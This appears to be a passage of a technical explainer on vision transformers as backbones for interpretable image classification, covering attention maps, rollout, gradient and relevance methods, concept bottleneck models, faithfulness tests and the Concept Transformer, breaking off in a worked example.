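# Vision transformers as backbones for interpretable image classification: attention maps and concept tokens

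## Background: vision transformers, concept layers and what a faithful explanation is

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "crow", usually with a probability for every label it has learned. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through millions of learned weights. A person can't find a checkable reason for the label in those weights, so researchers in interpretable image classification try to provide one. The reason may be a map of the image regions that mattered, or a list of concepts, which are properties a person can name and recognize, such as "curved beak".

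The vision transformer, a network design introduced in 2020, looks promising for both. It cuts the image into pieces and computes explicit numbers for how much each piece draws on every other. Whether those numbers explain the label depends on details of the computation. Researchers often use a vision transformer as a backbone, the part that turns an image into features, and place a classifier or a concept layer on top.

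### One image through a vision transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) took the transformer, a network built for text, and fed it image patches in place of words. The smallest of their three models, ViT-Base, has 86 million weights and is called ViT-B/16 when it uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

The network divides a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values, and a learned matrix turns them into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch token. The two counts match only by coincidence, because of this model's size. The network puts one more vector in front, the class token, which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. It adds a learned position vector to each of these 197 tokens, because nothing else in the model records where a patch came from. The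 position vectors hold no information about the image's layout when training begins, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby patches had similar position vectors after training.

Twelve layers follow. Each has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and then a small two-layer network that processes every token separately.

In the attention step each token produces three shorter vectors by multiplication with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, and uses the results to decide how much of each value to take. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, and with d the length of a query, the whole step is

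softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key. Dividing by √d keeps these products from growing with the vectors' dimension d. The softmax then turns each row into positive attention weights that sum to 1. For example, scaled products of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the value vectors. The weights therefore determine how much each value vector contributes to a token's average, but not what the value vectors contain.

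ViT-B/16 runs twelve of these operations in parallel in every layer. Each is called a "head" and has its own matrices, with d = 64, and a further matrix mixes the heads' outputs. Across the model's twelve layers, one image produces 144 tables of attention weights, each 197 × 197. A vision transformer therefore has no single attention map, and any map shown for one comes from a chosen layer and head or from an average over several.

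The result of the attention step does not replace the token. The network adds it to the old vector, and does the same after the small two-layer network:

z′ = attention(norm(z)) + z
z_new = MLP(norm(z′)) + z′

Here z stands for the tokens, "norm" for a rescaling and MLP for the two-layer network. These additions are the residual connections, which let a token that began as the patch in row 5, column 9 keep that patch's content as each layer adds to it.

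After the twelfth layer, the classifier uses only the class token, not the final patch tokens. In a fine-tuned model, one linear layer turns the class token into a score for each class. Patches therefore have their last effect on the class through the class token's row in the last attention table. The 196 weights in that row that refer to patches form a 14 × 14 picture, which is why so many published attention maps show this row. This method does not work for every transformer. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods on eight backbones in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, and none of the newer transformer designs among them, such as Swin and MaxViT, had a class token.

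### What a feature can depend on

The receptive field of a feature is the part of the image that can influence it. In a convolutional network, the older standard design, each feature comes from a small filter, commonly 3 × 3, that slides over the output of the layer below. With 3 × 3 filters, one layer gives a field 3 pixels wide, two give 5, and ten give 21. Most networks also shrink the feature grid between stages, which makes the field grow faster. Still, a feature in an early layer cannot depend on a distant part of the image, whatever the training data.

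In a vision transformer, a single attention layer is enough for any patch token to depend on the whole image. The softmax gives every token a weight above zero, so the new vector for the top-left patch includes a contribution from the bottom-right one.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured how far trained models use this freedom. For each head, it computed the average distance between a patch and the places it attended to, weighted by attention, over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some heads attended mostly to nearby patches and others attended across the whole image. In the highest layers, every head was global. Whether local heads developed depended on the amount of training data. Large models trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs, did not develop them in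 the early layers, and they classified less accurately than models first trained on about 300 million images.

Raghu and colleagues also estimated which pixels a feature responds to by taking the gradient of the feature at the center of the grid with respect to the input. In ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, the responsive area grew gradually with depth. In the vision transformer, it expanded to much more of the image about halfway through the network, but a strong peak remained on the token's own patch. The residual connections account for that peak, which was far weaker when measured just before the residual connection was added. Even in the last block, patch tokens resembled the input at their own position more than the input elsewhere.

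It is therefore partly justified to treat a patch token as representing its patch. But a token can resemble its own patch and still carry information from the other side of the image, so when an explanation highlights a patch because its token mattered, we can't be sure that the patch's own content mattered.

Features in convolutional networks are less local than the early layers suggest. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, a study of concept models on bird photographs, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual ResNet backbones end with receptive fields that cover most or all of the image. To get features that are local by construction, they had to switch to BagNet, a convolutional network that limited each feature to a square of at most 33 × 33 pixels in their experiments.

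### Concept bottleneck models

Heat maps show which regions of an image mattered to a prediction, but not what about those regions mattered. Concept layers try to fill that gap. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived an older idea, in which the network first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from those predictions alone. A function g maps the image x to a list of concept scores ĉ = g(x), and a second function f maps the scores to the class, ŷ = f(ĉ).

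For a photograph of a crow, the first function might give scores such as 0.97 for "black wing", 0.90 for "black bill" and 0.03 for "red belly". In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, the second function is a single linear layer, so the score for "crow" is a weighted sum of the concept scores, and a reader can see which concepts raised it. Other forms of f are possible, such as attention over the concepts, which *ASCENT-ViT* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2025) builds on.

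The design is meant to let people inspect the concept scores to see what a prediction is based on, and intervene by correcting them. If a shadow has led the model to score a brown wing as black, a birdwatcher who cannot name the species can still correct the wing color, and f computes the class again. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes intervention as replacing the predicted scores for a chosen set S of concepts with the true values, keeping the other predictions, and applying f to the mixed list. Because human attention is scarce, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) also sets a budget, the maximum number of concepts that a person may correct for each image.

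The correction works only if f has no other source of information. A designer might add a direct path from image to class, called a bypass, to recover some accuracy. Koh and colleagues explain that this path may carry its own evidence about wing color, so changing the wing score would no longer change all of the model's information about wings.

The team compared three training schemes on the birds. They trained f on the true concept labels, trained it on the predictions of an already trained g, or trained both parts jointly, so that classification errors also shaped the concept scores. The first two schemes gave species error rates of about 24%, the joint scheme 19.9%, and an ordinary network without concept training 17.5%. Joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it can do so by making the scores match their named concepts less closely. In a parallel experiment on grading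 arthritis from knee x-rays, a joint model that put very little weight on the concept labels got slightly worse when the team replaced its scores with the true values. With better-aligned x-ray models, correcting two of ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

The corrections in these tests came from the dataset's labels rather than from radiologists or birdwatchers. This amounts to assuming an expert who never makes mistakes, which is why Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic.

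### CUB, the bird dataset

Concept models need images with concept labels, and for most of this research those images come from CUB-200-2011, or CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, collected from Flickr. Each photograph is labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups; the group "belly color", for example, has 15 options. Each also has a bounding box around the bird and keypoints that give the pixel position and visibility of 15 body parts. Five paid online workers marked the parts in every image, and the dataset records the median position. The keypoints make CUB unusually useful here because researchers can use them to check whether a score for "red wing" is based on the part of the image that shows the wing.

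One worker labelled the attributes in each image and rated their certainty on a scale from 1 to 4. These workers were not bird experts, so one might call a belly red where another chose "rufous", a reddish brown. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wing", every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped attributes that applied to fewer than ten species, which left 112. Most later work on concept bottlenecks uses this version of the labels.

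After the vote, a label describes what a species typically looks like rather than what a worker reported seeing in a particular photograph. A photograph can therefore be labeled "black wing" even when a branch hides the wing or the bird is a brown juvenile. Because all photographs of a species now have the same 112 labels, a network that recognizes the species by any means can predict all of them correctly without using the wing, as Saralajew and colleagues observe. They also raise doubts about how reliable the labels are, whether before or after the vote.

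Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that the dataset's images overlap with ImageNet, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of the test images.

### Faithful, plausible, localized

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between the plausibility and faithfulness of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. For example, a correct "black wing" score for an image in which the wing is hidden would convince most readers but misinform them about the model. Image research adds a third property, localization, which is whether the explanation points to the region where the object or concept is.

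Imagine a classifier that labels a photograph "cow" entirely because of the grass. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, mention grass as just the sort of cue a network might pick up. Now consider some heat maps for this one prediction:

- A map that marks the grass is faithful. It misses the animal, and a person who expects a cow detector to respond to cows will find it odd.
- A map that marks a milking stall behind the cow may strike a person as sensible context. It is plausible, but the stall is neither the cow nor what the model used.
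- A map with one bright dot on the cow's flank is localized. Few people would accept a dot as a reason, and the model did not use the flank.

Most people would prefer the map that cleanly highlights the whole cow. It is plausible and localized but unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and a persuasive but unfaithful explanation for it, and they suggest that this may be the worst outcome.

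Jacovi and Goldberg draw practical rules from the distinction. People should not judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because they would need to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. Better user performance does not show that an explanation is faithful either. A system could highlight sensible words whenever it is right and punctuation whenever it is wrong, which would help users even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model computes its answer. A model that its designers call inherently interpretable has to pass the same tests as any other, and this rule applies to concept bottlenecks. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can still assess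 faithfulness only through proxies, whose conclusions can differ between tasks and models.

Localization is easier to measure, but the scores have to be compared with a baseline. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the box around the object. On the ImageNet photographs that Nishankar and colleagues used, the boxes were so large that random points scored about 0.6. One method scored a perfect 1.00 on the Swin transformer, but when they used exact outlines of the objects, only 51% of its highlighting fell on the object.

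### The deletion test

The most common proxy for faithfulness in images is to remove what the explanation marks as important and measure how the output changes. The usual version of this deletion test, from Petsiuk and colleagues, ranks pixels by claimed importance, erases them in descending order, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction erased. If the map found what the model relies on, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. For the grass-based cow classifier, a map highlighting the grass would correctly score better than one highlighting the cow, because the classifier relies on the grass.

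A low area could also mean that the model is fragile and fails whichever regions are erased. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) guards against this with an earlier version of the test, which removes regions twice, once with the most relevant first and once with the least relevant first, and measures the gap between the two curves. The test suits vision transformers because they already divide the image into patches. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) sets the 196 patches to zero one at a time in both orders. On ImageNet, its best-scoring method, BiCAM, had an area of 0.165 when the most important patches were removed first and 0.548 when they were removed last, a gap of 0.382.

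The test assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. If either wing is enough to identify a bird, erasing one will hardly change the probability, and a map that correctly marks both will look worse than it is.

A second difficulty is that removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, such as black, gray, blur or noise. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images and varied only the replacement. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement on both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

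They also proved that the problem arises even in a linear model, which adds up each input value xᵢ times a weight wᵢ. Setting xᵢ to zero removes wᵢxᵢ from the output, so the best ranking under that replacement orders inputs by wᵢxᵢ. Adding random noise to xᵢ changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, so the best ranking orders inputs by weight alone. Different explanation methods compute these two quantities, and each is optimal under its own replacement.

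In real networks, a half-erased photograph is also unlike anything in the training data, and the probability may fall for that reason alone. Picard and colleagues found that, among existing replacements for the erased parts of an image, those that removed the most information also produced the strangest images. With most of the replacements they checked, the model still predicted a class confidently when the whole image consisted of replacement values. A deletion score therefore depends on both the explanation and the replacement, so a small lead for one method under a single replacement is weak evidence that the method is more faithful.

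## Attention maps as explanations of the class decision

Patches last affect the class through the class token's row in the final attention matrix, so it seems natural to display that row as a heatmap and treat the bright patches as the reason for the label. Later methods also use the earlier layers, the value vectors or the class score. They differ in how much of the computation they leave out and in whether the map changes with the class being explained.

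### Last-layer attention

The simplest map shows the class token's row of the last layer's attention matrix, averaged over the heads and enlarged to the size of the image. It requires no computation beyond the prediction. The map leaves out the eleven earlier layers, the value vectors, the residual connection, the two-layer network that follows and the classifier. Because it doesn't depend on the classifier, the map is the same whether a user asks why the model chose "crow" or why it rejected "gull".

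The most obvious problem with using attention maps as explanations is that they leave out the value vectors. Suppose each value vector has only two numbers, and the weighted average of these vectors gives the score for "crow" as its first number and the score for "gull" as its second.

| Patch | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (0.02, 0.01) | (0.012, 0.006) |
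| B | 0.1 | (4, −3) | (0.4, −0.3) |
| All others | 0.3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Patch A has six times the weight of patch B, but B adds about 33 times as much to the crow score. B also lowers the gull score by 0.3, which a map of positive weights cannot show. A real model has more steps between the value vectors and the scores, but the softmax still does not tie large weights to large value vectors. The weights in a row have to sum to 1, so a head can add little for some image by putting most of its weight on a token with a near-zero value vector. The same arithmetic applies when a model attends to named concepts instead of patches.

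### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers debated whether attention explains a model's predictions before vision transformers existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent text classifiers, an older kind of network that reads words in order. One of their main findings was that shuffling the attention weights often left the prediction unchanged (recounted in Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, *There is More to Attention*, 2025). This can happen when the value vectors resemble each other, because almost any weights then give a similar average.

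Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that even if other weights could have led to the same answer, the weights the model used may still have played a part, and that an explanation need not be the only one possible. A 2022 review by Bibal and colleagues took a middle position, that attention may be one explanation of a model's behavior but not the only one.

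The exchange settles little for images because it concerned models with one attention layer over words, whereas ViT-B/16 produces 144 attention matrices for each image.

### Attention rollout

By the last layer, every patch token contains information from other patches, so attention to a token is no longer attention to one patch. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured this problem on a six-layer text transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. The rank correlation between this change and the class token's attention was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the sixth.

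Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the mixing back to the input. If we ignore the value vectors and the two-layer networks, a layer with attention table A turns the tokens z into z + Az, which equals (A + I)z, where I is the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again. Rollout multiplies these tables layer by layer:

R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_{L−1}, with R₀ = I

A_L is the attention matrix of layer L, averaged over the heads. Entry (i, j) of R_L is the share of token i that the method attributes to input token j, and the class token's row becomes the heatmap.

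An example with three tokens and two layers is small enough to work through by hand. Each row below gives the numbers for the class token, patch 1 and patch 2, in that order.

| Token | Its row in A₁ | Its row in R₁ = ½(A₁ + I) |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Patch 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.55, 0.40 |
| Patch 2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 |

In the second layer, let the class token's attention row be (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Adding the identity and halving gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the class token's row in R₂ is

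0.6 × (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) + 0.3 × (0.05, 0.55, 0.40) + 0.1 × (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) = (0.38, 0.29, 0.33)

Last-layer attention gives patch 1 three times the weight of patch 2. Rollout puts patch 2 slightly ahead because much of patch 1's content came from patch 2 in the first layer. Patch 2's rollout score of 0.33 consists of 0.12 that reached the class token directly in the first layer, 0.12 that reached it through patch 1, and 0.09 that reached it directly in the second layer. The largest share, 0.38, stays with the class token and does not appear in the heatmap.

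Rollout assumes an equal split between a token's old and new content. If we leave out the identity matrix and multiply the raw attention tables, the two patches get 0.16 and 0.72 instead of 0.29 and 0.33. In a real network, the split depends on the lengths of the vectors that the layer adds, which rollout doesn't use.

Rollout also ignores the value vectors, the two-layer networks and the differences between heads. It does not depend on the class, and since all its entries are positive, it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for the exact evolution of the model's hidden states.

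On the verb task, rollout raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. Abnar and Zuidema also tested a sentiment classifier, where rollout's correlation with another importance measure, based on gradients, was only 0.13, against 0.09 for raw attention. They advise caution because of the number of simplifying assumptions. Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input. It did about as well on the verb task, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

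### Gradient-weighted attention

The gradient of a class score with respect to an attention weight is how fast the score changes as that weight grows. In the two-patch example, the crow score is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 4, so the gradient is 0.02 for A's weight and 4 for B's. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.012 and 0.4, exactly the contributions in the table. The same calculation for "gull" gives 0.006 and −0.3. The gradient therefore depends on both the value vectors and the class. In a deep network, the product only estimates the effect of removing a patch, because the gradient describes a tiny change in the weight and removing a patch is a large change.

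Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, built this idea into rollout. For each layer they compute

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

and multiply the results across layers. Here ∇A holds the gradients for the chosen class, R the relevance that a separate backward calculation assigns to each attention weight, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The plus sign sets negative products to zero, so evidence against the class drops out of the map.

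They tested the method on ViT-Base by masking the pixels of ImageNet photographs, most relevant first, and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The method scored 17.0%, compared with 20.1% for rollout and 24.0% for last-layer attention. Using only the last layer, without rollout, still gave 18.0%, so most of the gain came from the gradients and relevance.

The same experiment showed that a method can take the class as an input and still produce almost the same map for any class. An older form of relevance propagation scored 41.94% when the target was the predicted class and 41.93% when it was the labeled class.

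BiCAM, the method in *What Helps---and What Hurts*, keeps the negative values. In each of the last eight of twelve layers, it takes the dot product of a patch's value vector with the gradient of the class score at the class token, then multiplies the result by the attention weight. It does this calculation, the same one as in the two-patch example, for each head and layer and sums the results. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, a query for "tusker" marks the elephant as supporting evidence and the zebra as opposing evidence, and a query for "zebra" reverses the two. Because BiCAM sums over layers instead of tracing tokens back, it attributes everything a patch token holds in layer 8 to that patch, including content that came from other tokens.

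The table compares methods on ViT-B/16 by the gap between the two deletion orders, so higher is better.

| Method | ImageNet | VOC photographs with at least two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.2685 | 0.1481 |
| Relevance propagation (Chefer and colleagues) | 0.3404 | 0.4030 |
| AG-CAM, another gradient-weighted method | 0.3691 | 0.4270 |
| BiCAM | 0.3824 | 0.4626 |

Rollout does much worse on photographs with several kinds of object, as we would expect, because it can't produce a separate map for each class. The ranking of the best methods is less certain. On ImageNet, AG-CAM did slightly better than BiCAM when the most important patches were removed first (0.161 against 0.165), and BiCAM's lead came entirely from the test that removed the least important patches first.

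BiCAM's settings also favor localization over faithfulness. On VOC, using all twelve layers raised faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.475 but cut the overlap with the object's outline from 0.370 to 0.284. Another setting, the temperature, flattens the attention weights before BiCAM uses them, so the map is based on weights that the model did not compute.

### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the class score and distributes it backward. Each unit passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For example, a unit with relevance 2 whose inputs contributed 3 and 1 passes back 1.5 and 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the bias terms and small stabilizing constants absorb.

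Two operations in a transformer cause problems for this way of propagating relevance. An attention layer multiplies the attention matrix A by the value matrix V, and both depend on the image. If we apply the ordinary rule to both factors, each receives the full amount of relevance and the total doubles. A residual connection preserves the total but can split it into very large parts of opposite sign. When it adds 100 and −99 to get 1, for example, one unit of relevance becomes 100 for one input and −99 for the other. Chefer and colleagues rescaled the relevance after each such step to control both effects.

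A simpler remedy, used in *HiLRP* (2026), is to treat the attention weights as constants and send all relevance through the values. The resulting map accounts for the content that reached the class token but not for the sizes of the attention weights, so it can miss a patch's effect on the weights of other patches. Patch A, for example, has a weight of 0.6 but almost nothing in its value vector. If we remove it from the attention calculation, the softmax divides its weight among the rest, which raises B's weight from 0.1 to 0.25 and the crow score from 0.412 to 1.0. Patch A contributed almost no content, but it lowered the score by taking weight away from B.

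Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance along both routes. Each product of a weight and a value splits its relevance equally between the two. The share that goes to the weights continues back through the softmax by the rule

Rᵢ = xᵢ (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where xᵢ is a scaled product of query and key, sᵢ is the attention weight that results from it, and R′ is the relevance that has arrived at the weights. The subtracted term represents the competition between tokens. From there the relevance passes to the queries and keys, and then on to the layer below. Nishankar and colleagues include a relevance method that takes both routes in their benchmark across backbones.

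AttnLRP starts from the score of the chosen class, so its map depends on the class. It leaves out less of the network than the other three approaches but still relies on conventions, such as the equal split. Conservation doesn't guarantee a correct map, since dividing the score evenly among all 196 patches would also conserve it. The extra work takes little time. Ayyar and colleagues measured 0.09 seconds per image for AttnLRP on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.011 for rollout and 0.18 for the method of Chefer and colleagues.

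### High-norm patch tokens and registers

Attention maps of large vision transformers often have bright dots on empty sky or a blank wall. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues traced these dots to patch tokens with unusually long vectors. Such high-norm tokens make up about 2% of all patch tokens in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that Meta trained without labels. They tend to be in background regions with little detail. Darcet and colleagues proposed that the network reuses them to store information about the whole image because their own patches contain little information.

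Such a dot is misleading because the token's vector no longer describes the patch under the dot, even though the class token may draw on that vector and the attention weight may therefore be correct. Rollout can only partly fix this, because it traces the attention weights back without accounting for how the token's content has changed.

Darcet and colleagues addressed this by adding register tokens, extra learned vectors that belong to no patch and give the network somewhere else to store such information. DINOv2 with registers has four. Its attention maps are smoother and have fewer stray dots, but they leave out the weight that the class token places on the registers, because registers have no position in the image. If half the weight goes to registers, the map shows only the other half, usually rescaled to full brightness.

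Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, provide evidence that the omitted part matters. They broke the tokens in layer 8 of the smallest DINOv2 model into features, switched off the five most active ones and measured how much the later patch representations changed. When they did this to register tokens, the similarity to the original patch representations fell by 48%. Switching off the five least active features lowered it by 47%, so the effect can't come from what the particular features stood for. Replacing one whole register with its average hardly mattered, but replacing two lowered the similarity by about 0.5, so the model apparently depends on the registers as a group.

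For high-norm patch tokens in the standard model, the drop was only 0.3%, and their features mostly responded to texture and background. This fits poorly with the idea that these tokens store information about the whole image, but the test may have examined the wrong tokens. Earlier researchers saw high-norm tokens emerge as DINOv2 models grew to the largest sizes. Varma and colleagues used the smallest DINOv2 model and selected the 2.37% of its patch tokens with the highest norms, a rule that selects tokens in any model, even one where no norms are unusually high.

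### An audit on silicon wafers

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared several explanations of a small vision transformer, which they trained from scratch with patches of 4 × 4 pixels. The model sorted wafer maps into nine classes by defect pattern. Each map is a 64 × 64 image in which each pixel marks a chip as working or defective. They ran the deletion test on 198 test maps, setting the erased pixels to zero.

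| Explanation | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 |
| Attention rollout | 0.221 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 |
| Random order | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |

The last-layer figure is an average over three training runs. Rollout averaged 0.211 over three runs, so following attention through all twelve layers clearly helped on this task. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the probability changes, did better still. It doesn't use the model's internals, but it needs 4,000 predictions per image.

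Grad-CAM, a method from convolutional networks that weights a layer's features by the gradient of the class score, scored 0.492, no better than chance. This may be because of how Jia and colleagues applied it. They targeted the last encoder layer, and the Grad-CAM map in their example came out blank. Chefer and colleagues point out that only the class token feeds the classifier after the last transformer layer, so the gradient is zero at every patch. They had to apply Grad-CAM to the last attention table instead. The score of 0.492 is therefore weak evidence against gradient methods for transformers.

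Rollout's success also depended on how the team removed pixels. Setting them to zero is a natural way to remove a defect, because zero stands for empty background on a wafer map. When the team blurred the pixels instead, rollout's area rose to 0.693, and it no longer did better than Grad-CAM applied to a convolutional network. They suggest that blurring a compact cluster of defects leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognize.

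The team also tested a transformer pretrained on ImageNet on photographs of manufactured objects. Rollout scored 0.770 there, last-layer attention 0.857 and RISE 0.656. Yet the rollout maps overlapped more with the true defects (0.244) than the Grad-CAM maps of the study's three other networks did (at most 0.141). An inspector would probably have preferred the rollout map, although it did poorly at showing which pixels the model needed.

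### Filtered attention and human gaze

Ayyar and colleagues tried to improve attention-based explanations by filtering the attention. Standard rollout averages the heads first, which can obscure a clear pattern in one head when others are flat. They instead ran rollout separately for each head, kept only values well above that head's mean, and combined the heads, giving more weight to those with a stronger peak. A second version multiplies the attention weights by their class gradients before the rollout.

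They assessed plausibility by comparing the maps with gaze records, available for 284 photographs, of people identifying the style of Mexican buildings. They assessed faithfulness with the deletion test.

| Method | Correlation with gaze (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.410 | 0.345 |
| Filtered rollout | 0.450 | 0.323 |
| Filtered rollout with class gradients | 0.489 | 0.282 |
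| AttnLRP | 0.417 | 0.315 |

Filtering improved both measures, and class gradients improved them further. The deletion areas varied a lot between images, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.19, so the averages are a poor guide to which method will do best on a given photograph.

The ranking did not carry over to other images. On everyday scenes from the SALICON dataset, AttnLRP had the lowest deletion area, 0.312, while the other methods fell between 0.321 and 0.325. In a test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that compared both orders of removal, AttnLRP also came first, followed by the filtered class-specific map. Ayyar and colleagues found AttnLRP's maps harder to read because of their checkerboard texture. They value agreement with gaze in its own right, though this agreement cannot show that a map is faithful.

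### When the removal method changes the verdict

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, kept the model and the explanations fixed and changed how they removed patches. Their classifier sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, using a pretrained vision transformer for the slices and a second transformer to combine them. They tested it on 116 scans. In one version of the deletion test, they painted patches black, with a value outside the range of any real scan. In another, they used attention masking, which excludes the patches from the attention calculation.

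| Class-specific method | Black patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM (gradient-weighted attention) | 0.352 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.358 | 0.417 |

All the methods beat a random order with attention masking, and two stand out, but with black patches they look about as good as random. Judging by the random row, black squares lower the model's confidence quickly wherever they fall, so a good ranking can do little better. The black-patch test alone could therefore make it seem that none of the maps reflects the model. Poolpol and colleagues regard attention masking as the more principled test. Grad-CAM's strong result contrasts with its failure on the wafer transformer.

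Last-layer attention and rollout can't target a particular class, so comparing them directly with the class-specific methods in the table puts them at a disadvantage. To correct for this, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific map over the three classes and repeated the test with attention masking. Gradient-weighted rollout went from 0.336 to 0.409, about level with plain rollout at 0.413 and last-layer attention at 0.407. Grad-CAM worsened to 0.475, not far from the random order. Much of the gradient methods' lead on these scans seems to come from class information. However, the averaged versions also used absolute gradients where the originals kept only positive ones, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole difference.

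## The Concept Transformer: classifying by attention to named concepts

A classifier can also attend to named concepts instead of image patches. In *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022) introduced the Concept Transformer, a module that replaces the classifier at the end of a backbone. It compares the image's tokens with concept tokens, learned vectors that each stand for a concept such as "black wing", and computes the class from the resulting attention weights.

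The Concept Transformer's design responds to the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Attention weights become hard to interpret when later layers process the result further, so the Concept Transformer allows only a linear step and an average after the attention. This makes it possible to calculate how each weight affected each class score. Rigotti and colleagues conclude that the explanations are faithful by design, but their proof establishes something narrower than that phrase suggests.

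### From patch tokens to class scores

The backbone delivers P patch tokens, 196 of them for ViT-B/16. The module adds C concept tokens, which are the same for every image, and connects the two sets by cross-attention. The queries come from the patches, and the keys and values come from the concepts:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Q has one row per patch and K has one row per concept, so A is a P × C matrix. The softmax normalizes each row, so each patch's weights over the concepts sum to 1. The entry α_pc is patch p's weight on concept c.

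The values V come from the concept tokens, so they no longer depend on the image once training has ended. This is the main difference from attention inside the backbone, where every image has its own value vectors. A learned matrix O turns each value vector into one number per class, and the score for class i is the average over patches:

score_i = (1/P) Σ_p [AVO]_pi

Since V and O are fixed, we can multiply them in advance. Let β = VO, so that β_ci is the weight of concept c for class i. The average over patches then only affects A, and we can write it as γ_c = (1/P) Σ_p α_pc. This gives

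score_i = Σ_c γ_c β_ci

and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This is a multinomial logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, with the γ_c as its inputs. Rigotti and colleagues call γ_c the relevance score of concept c. The relevance scores are positive and add up to 1, because each row of A does.

This form resembles that of the classifiers in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), which add up interpretable features, each multiplied by a coefficient that may vary slowly with the input. The Concept Transformer's coefficients are fixed, which makes the sum easier to read. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also required that there be few features and that each be an interpretable representation of the input, and the algebra above guarantees neither condition.

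### A worked example

In a small example, the model uses three concepts to classify an image with two patches as "crow" or "gull". The first patch has attention weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) over the concepts, and the second has (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

| Concept | γ | Weights β (crow, gull) | Contribution γβ (crow, gull) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 0.4 | (2, 0) | (0.8, 0) |
| White belly | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |
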